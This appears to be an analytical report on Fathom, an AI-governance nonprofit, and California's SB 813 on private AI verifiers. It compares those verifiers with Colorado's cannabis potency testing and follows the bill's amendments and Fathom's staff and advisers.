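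| Year | Flower samples | Where the samples came from | THC on label | THC measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 23 | Researchers' purchases at 10 dispensaries | 20.3% | 15.0% |
| 2025 | 178 | A secret shopper at 52 dispensaries | 22.5% | 20.8% |
| 2026 | 35 | Volunteers in a study of impairment | 23.1% | 18.1% |

(The 2026 figures are medians and the others are means. The 2023 label figure uses the lowest number on each package.)

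The 2025 study is the most reliable because the shopper visited 19 counties and the chemists saw only numbered samples. Colorado lets a label differ from the true potency by up to 15%. The THC labels on about 44% of the flower products were off by more than that, with 54 too high and 23 too low. Only four of 99 concentrates, such as oils and waxes, had labels that far off. The chemists worked for MedPharm, which grows and makes marijuana products, but they could not have favored particular brands without seeing the labels.

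The smaller studies found larger gaps, but their methods were weaker. In the 2023 study, 16 of the 23 samples were more than 15% below the lowest figure on the label, but the researchers had chosen samples opportunistically and reused some from other projects. Volunteers in the 2026 study brought in marijuana they already had, which would exaggerate the gap because THC breaks down in storage.

The labeling errors could reflect fraud or the difficulty of measuring plants. Buds from different parts of a plant vary, while oils are more uniform, which could explain why concentrates did so well. But ordinary measurement error should produce about as many low labels as high ones, and in all three studies flower labels tended to overstate THC. Limbacher and colleagues blamed market incentives. Schwabe and colleagues thought that incentives, weak oversight and the lack of standard testing methods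 probably all contributed. No study followed a producer from one laboratory to another, so the case for lab shopping in Colorado rests on what people in the trade say and on the pattern of the errors.

Stronger evidence comes from Washington State and Nevada, where an analysis cited by Schwabe and colleagues found a suspicious number of test results just above 20% THC. The spike was sharpest at two Washington laboratories whose licenses had recently been suspended.

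### The race to the bottom

On the podcast with Hadfield and Freedman, Labenz objected that if AI companies choose and pay their own verifiers, they will pick the most permissive ones. He had worked in financial services before the 2008 crash and had seen the credit rating agencies become "basically worthless".

Hadfield replied that the government had required bond issuers to get ratings but had shielded the agencies from liability and hardly checked their work. In a regulatory market, a verifier would have to keep showing results or lose its license, and its competitors would have a reason to report it if it slacked. Freedman added that AI laboratories should not fund the verifiers they use, and that a verifier must be able to refuse a certificate and stay in business. One that needs to pass four out of five laboratories to survive will find a way to do so. Hadfield expected companies to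 pay for the service, so Freedman's rule presumably allows fees but not start-up money. Freedman also wanted several states to watch the same verifier, so that one state's withdrawal would alert the others.

This answers the comparison with rating agencies fairly well, but it answers the comparison with cannabis laboratories less well, because Colorado did license its laboratories and could revoke their licenses. MJBizDaily's *Colorado marijuana testing lab's potency certification is suspended* (2022) reported that RM3 Labs had lost its certification for potency testing but could still test for contaminants. Its founder said the dispute was about removing stems and seeds from samples. RM3 did not lose its license until 2025, when it also received a $200,000 fine, after investigators concluded that it had been inflating potency. Michigan regulators took even longer with Viridis Laboratories,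 which they began reviewing in 2020 and closed in 2025 after a long legal fight, according to Moody on the Market's *Michigan marijuana testing lab closed after allegations of inflated potency levels*.

Clark and Hadfield had argued that a government would find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand companies. Colorado had ten testing laboratories when Schwabe and colleagues wrote.

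The state also did too little checking of its own. A state audit in October 2026 found that the marijuana regulator made too few random checks at dispensaries and that nearly 75% of the marijuana processed for sale from 2023 through 2025 had not been tested for pesticides (Osher, 2026, *Colorado Marijuana Regulators Failed to Protect Consumers From Potential Contamination, Audit Finds*). Three years earlier, the state auditor had told the same agency to improve its inspections and enforcement (Colorado Office of the State Auditor, 2023, *State Needs to Improve Inspections of Retail Marijuana Stores*). Money was part of the problem. A bill before the Colorado General Assembly to move product testing to the health department described the agency as facing "fiscal and operational constraints".

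Hadfield could fairly say that Colorado never tried her system, because it depends on the checks that the state neglected. But nothing in the design makes a legislature pay for those checks, and she and Clark warned in their first paper that private regulators might help their clients cheat. *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, says that governments need enough expertise to make the threat of losing a license realistic. *Both eyes open* (2023), a mathematical model of the idea, assumes a government strong enough to make every AI company use a regulator. The reply to Labenz therefore moves the problem from the verifier to the government without solving it. Hadfield more or less accepted this on the podcast, saying that the system was only as good as the government's capacity to oversee it.

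Freedman called cannabis "a much simpler policy than AI is ever gonna be". Cannabis potency is a single number, and anyone with a laboratory can buy the same product and retest it. Some harms from AI have no reporting system, and Freedman acknowledged that the first failure could be so catastrophic that it would not matter whether the company had followed the rules. He wanted SB 813 to exclude harms on that scale. Excluding them would make the promise of checking results more believable but leave the worst risks to some other kind of regulation.

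Cannabis testing had handicaps that AI verification would not share. Federal law bars university scientists from buying or handling the marijuana sold in shops, which excludes the most obvious independent checkers. Cannabis customers also reward a high THC figure, while a business buying a chatbot, as Hadfield pointed out, wants one that doesn't make things up. That demand could give honest AI verifiers an advantage that honest cannabis laboratories never had. But the demand is weaker when the harm falls on someone other than the buyer, and a company would get the same legal protection from a lax verifier as from a strict one as long as both kept their state licenses.

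## How Fathom's work, staff and advisers developed

When Fathom launched in July 2024, it promised polling, a research network and an annual summit. Eight months later it was sponsoring a bill in the California Senate. By fall 2026 the bill had become law, and Fathom had a new chief executive and a much larger staff.

### From workshops to a bill

The summit became the Ashby Workshops, which Fathom held in Middleburg, Virginia, in January 2025. According to Fathom's *The Ashby Workshops 2025 Report Highlights*, 180 leaders from government, business, academia and civil society attended. The invited attendees listened to panels and took part in scenario planning, working through how an imagined future might unfold.

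On January 27, Fathom (2025) announced a fellowship program. It named only one fellow, Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University. His subject was private governance, which Fathom defined as standards "devised outside formal government structures but with essential oversight". Fathom had therefore chosen its main idea within about six months of its launch, while it still described itself as a channel for the public's views.

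Ball's paper on private governance came out that spring, and so did SB 813. The bill's author was Jerry McNerney, a Democratic state senator, whose office promoted it in *McNerney Introduces Bill to Establish Safety Standards for Artificial Intelligence* as a "third-way" model. Fathom was the sponsor, which in California means an outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it. (Decoded called Fathom a co-sponsor, but the legislature's own analyses list no other sponsor.)

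On April 21, 2025, Fathom published an open letter supporting the bill. Fathom's *Prominent AI Scholars Back Private Governance Model in California* (2025) names Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most prominent scientists in AI, among the signers. When the Senate Judiciary Committee considered the bill eight days later, Fathom was the only organization listed in support, along with 21 individuals.

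### How SB 813 changed

Under the March 26, 2025, version, the attorney general would have approved private verifiers, then called MROs, to certify AI products. If a certified product injured someone or damaged property, the company would have had a defense against any claim except one for intentional misconduct. This defense was broader than the one in Freedman's article for Fathom, which did not cover gross negligence.

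The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), described this as near-total immunity. It gave the example of a company that buys certified software for self-driving cars, notices serious safety problems and puts the cars on the road anyway. If one of the cars killed a pedestrian, the family could not have held the company or the software's developer liable. The analysis argued that companies take care partly because they can be sued, and that the bill would remove this incentive. Companies using certified software would also have had a reason not to look for problems, since not knowing about them would make it harder to prove the companies had caused harm on purpose.

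Fathom answers this kind of objection in general terms on its *Approach* page. It predicts a "tort nightmare" in which AI products cause harm and courts struggle to decide who is liable for compensation, and it argues that verification would help prevent this. That is a fair argument for clearer standards, but it does not explain why a careless company should avoid paying damages, which was the committee's main complaint.

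Fathom also had a stake in the bill it was sponsoring, because it hoped to become an MRO itself. The bill would have required the attorney general to approve at least one MRO, and Fathom told the committee that only a handful of organizations, including itself, were likely to qualify. A coalition of technology, democracy and children's groups doubted that any American organization besides Fathom met the requirements.

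McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a weaker protection, a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken due care. He also agreed that the attorney general should write conflict-of-interest rules that would require MROs to report on their boards and donors. Fathom would presumably have had to disclose its donors if it became an MRO. The committee then approved the bill 10–0, with three members not voting.

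Legal protection continued to shrink as the bill moved through the legislature:

| Version | Who would approve verifiers | What a certificate or audit would do in court |
|---|---|---|
| March 26, 2025 | Attorney general | Defeat injury and property claims, except for intentional misconduct |
| After the April 2025 hearing | Attorney general | Create a presumption of due care, which contrary evidence could overturn |
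| June 16, 2026 | A state agency, using a new commission's criteria | Nothing specified |
| September 9, 2026 (the law) | Government Operations Agency | Count as relevant evidence without settling the case |

McNerney changed "MRO" to "IVO" in the bill when he amended it on January 5, 2026, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026). The amended bill gave the state's part of the work to a new commission on AI standards. The Senate passed the bill on January 27, according to BillSponsor's *California Senate Bill 813*.

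By the summer, the list of opponents had changed. In 2025 it had included the Consumer Attorneys of California and the Children's Advocacy Institute as well as business groups. By July 1, 2026, only business groups remained, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), and the supporters included Oakland Privacy, the Omidyar Network and Mothers Against Media Addiction. The loss of the legal shield probably explains much of this, since the earlier coalition had asked McNerney to remove it. (The list of supporters also included Meridian Governance, which is Fathom's own lobbying organization and should not count as independent support.)

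The California Chamber of Commerce said it would oppose the bill unless McNerney amended it, arguing that no seven commissioners could understand AI in medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses it. McNerney agreed in July to several changes, including the clause on evidence, and the legislature later dropped the commission.

On August 30, the Assembly passed the bill 67–6, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes 37–0. Fathom (2026) accurately wrote that the legislature passed it "overwhelmingly". Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on September 9 together with AB 1405, a companion bill on AI auditors. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reported that OpenAI supported both bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them because it feared a separate set of rules for California.

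### What the law does

The final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, is much more modest than Fathom's model. It gives the Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028 to decide how an auditor can apply to become an IVO, what qualifications it needs and when the state can suspend or remove it. The agency must consider whether an applicant has enough technical staff and is independent of the companies it assesses. An IVO may charge those companies market rates, but the fee cannot depend on the result.

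No company has to hire an IVO. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that follows a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This may add little for companies, because courts could already consider whether a company had followed reasonable safety standards, as the Consumer Attorneys pointed out in 2025.

The law sets no safety outcomes for IVOs to check and does not require the agency to set any. Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency judges whether they are competent to use them. California has therefore adopted the approval of private experts from Hadfield's regulatory market, but not the public targets meant to stop those experts from competing on leniency.

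StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) referred to California's "new audit requirements", which makes SB 813 sound stricter than it is. Illinois had gone further in July with a law requiring major frontier AI developers to have an annual independent audit. AB 1405 restricts auditors, who from January 1, 2029 must register with California before conducting the audits it covers.

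According to Fathom (2026), Newsom issued an executive order on September 18, nine days after signing the bills, to speed up their implementation. The order also called for expert recommendations on further measures. One proposal was to require frontier AI companies to have independent verifiers working inside them, which would go much further than SB 813. On November 18, Newsom released a roadmap for carrying out the new laws. Fathom (2026) said the roadmap reflected many of Fathom's recommendations, but Fathom sponsored the law and has a strong incentive to emphasize the overlap.

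### Other states and Congress

Freedman hoped other states would copy McNerney's bill and create a policy "that can be national, even if it's not federal". He said this in *How Big Tech is trying to shut down California's AI rules*, a news article excerpted on McNerney's website. Some states have taken up the idea, though mostly cautiously.

Virginia was the first state to act. Fathom (2026) reported that the governor signed a law in April 2026, after votes of 84–14 and 40–0, requiring a legislative commission to study a framework for IVOs. The law did not create any verifiers. The next month Connecticut's legislature approved a pilot program that Fathom described as the first of its kind, and Ohio was considering an IVO bill. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that developers working across state lines would face several sets of "best practices" that might conflict. Freedman argued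 that states' negligence laws are similar, but that similarity would not help a company whose verifiers in two states wanted incompatible tests.

The idea also reached Congress in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill. It would have a federal center license IVOs and require large frontier developers to hire one. The draft was closer to Clark and Hadfield's original proposal than to Fathom's voluntary system. The two representatives introduced the FRONTIER Act the following month, and Fathom nevertheless welcomed it as the most complete federal plan yet for independent verification.

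### Advisers and research partners

Fathom launched with seven advisers, and all seven were still among the 18 "affiliate members" on its website in June 2026:

| | Launch advisers, still listed in 2026 | Added by June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI research and technology | Andy Hickl, Steve Omohundro | Yoshua Bengio |
| National security and defense | Hugh W. Howard III, Jeff Alstott, Gregory C. Allen | Michèle Flournoy, Paul Scharre, James Adams |
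| AI policy and governance | | Gillian Hadfield, Dean Ball, Robert Trager, Zach Graves, Kay Firth-Butterfield |
| Politics, society and ethics | Eitan Hersh, S. Craig Watkins | Danielle Allen, Peter Railton |

(The categories are approximate, since several of these people work in more than one field.)

The new members follow the change in Fathom's work. The first group could advise on security, technology and public opinion, while the largest group of new members works on how to govern AI. Bengio and Firth-Butterfield had also signed the open letter for SB 813, so their support for the bill and their place on the list are not separate endorsements. Fathom does not explain on the page what an affiliate member does, so the list is better evidence of whom Fathom knows than of who shapes its decisions.

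Two of the original advisers, Alstott and Allen, led centers that Fathom's launch release named as the first members of its research network, which would study how to use AI for national security and defense. Alstott directed RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center, and Allen directed the Wadhwani Center for AI and Advanced Technologies at CSIS.

It is unclear whether Fathom paid RAND or CSIS. The release does not mention payment. Kindora lists eight grants from Fathom. The two largest went to other organizations and the other six total $257,500, so any grant to RAND or CSIS would have been fairly small. Fathom could also have paid for research under a contract, which would not appear as a grant. CSIS later interviewed Freedman on a podcast, and its research partnership with Fathom is relevant to how listeners judge the interview.

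### Ball and Hadfield

Ball had been a fellow only briefly when he left in early 2025 for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, where he helped draft the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Fathom did not claim that he had promoted private governance there. After the plan came out, he returned to private work and, according to Fathom, "quickly rejoined" the fellowship program. By October he was also a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, one of Fathom's grant recipients.

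Hadfield's roles overlap more. Fathom announced her as a senior adviser in October 2025 and listed her as an affiliate member in June 2026. On September 23, 2026, Newsom chose her as one of four experts to advise on the recommendations his executive order required, according to *Newsom Names AI Experts to Advance 'Kill Switch' and Independent Oversight* (2026). The others were Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer; Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office; and Rob Reich, a Stanford professor.

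Hadfield was an obvious choice, given her long work on regulatory markets. But she was one of four people advising California on independent verification, and she had recently advised Fathom, which sponsored the state's law on the subject. The report on the appointments listed her posts at Johns Hopkins and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research center, but did not mention Fathom. Although Fathom had published her role on its website, the connection is relevant to anyone weighing the advice.

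### Staff and leadership

On October 21, 2025, Fathom announced that new hires had more than doubled its staff. It named nine people, including Hadfield, which implies that it had no more than eight before. The six in senior roles were:

| Name | Role at Fathom | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Jamie Van Leeuwen | Philanthropic partnerships | Philanthropy and start-ups |
| Shana Mansbach | Communications and strategy | Adviser to Democrats Antony Blinken, Kamala Harris and John Kerry; deputy communications director for Nancy Pelosi |
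| Jake Swanton | State policy | Lyft, Pew Charitable Trusts; legislative director for Mark Udall, a Democratic senator from Colorado |
| Jamie Chou | Strategy and special projects | Google, Accenture, Virta Health |
| Max Docksey | Senior adviser | Republican National Committee, Republican State Leadership Committee |
| Gillian Hadfield | Senior adviser | Johns Hopkins University |

The three more junior hires came from journalism, education policy and FWD.us, an advocacy group. Fathom also added a fellow, Dex Hunter-Torricke, who had managed communications at Google, Facebook and SpaceX. Fathom refuses donations from Google and Facebook but has no stated rule against hiring people who worked for them.

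Fathom calls itself nonpartisan, and the October hires included people from both parties, though the balance was uneven. Mansbach and Swanton became vice presidents, while Docksey, the only hire with a stated Republican background, was an adviser and was not on the team page the following June. That page doesn't list anyone's party background, so it doesn't show how the staff as a whole leaned.

By June 2026 the team page listed 16 people. Two of the titles, vice president of AI assurance provider services and director of member services, suggest that Fathom was building a business network for verifiers as well as lobbying for laws. In March it had described working with evaluation companies and their potential customers. It is less clear whether Fathom still wanted to be a verifier itself. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, published in August 2026, praised a system in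 which the builder, the tester and the standard-setter are three separate entities. Under the 2025 bill, an MRO, which Fathom hoped to become, would have both set standards and certified products against them.

Fathom changed chief executives between these two staff lists. Blake Pierson still held the position in October 2025, when he said that Fathom was building its team "as aggressively as we are intentionally". By June 2026, Freedman was chief executive and Bri Treece was president. Neither the October release nor the team page gives a date or a reason for the change. It is also unclear whether Pierson and Julie Crabill left Fathom or stayed in roles that the page doesn't list.

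Treece's title of co-founder is harder to explain, given her absence from the launch release. Ball had thanked her in his 2025 paper, so she was not a complete newcomer in 2026. She may have helped to start Fathom while working elsewhere, or Fathom may have given her the title later in recognition of her role. Her appointment brought in experience that the original three lacked. According to *Bri Treece*, she had helped to run the Center for AI Safety and founded its Action Fund, which connects technical experts with governments. Fathom's two most senior people were now Freedman, the chief executive, whose background was in government policy, and Treece, whose background was in AI safety. Pierson, by contrast, had come from building technology products.

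### The Executive Council

On October 29, 2026, Fathom (2026) announced an Executive Council to promote independent oversight of AI. The headline described the council as a bipartisan group of former governors, national security leaders and AI experts, but neither the headline nor the summary named them. Fathom has won most of its support in state capitals, so former governors would be useful to it, particularly in persuading sitting governors. The members' names are needed to judge how bipartisan the council is and whether they have financial ties to AI companies.
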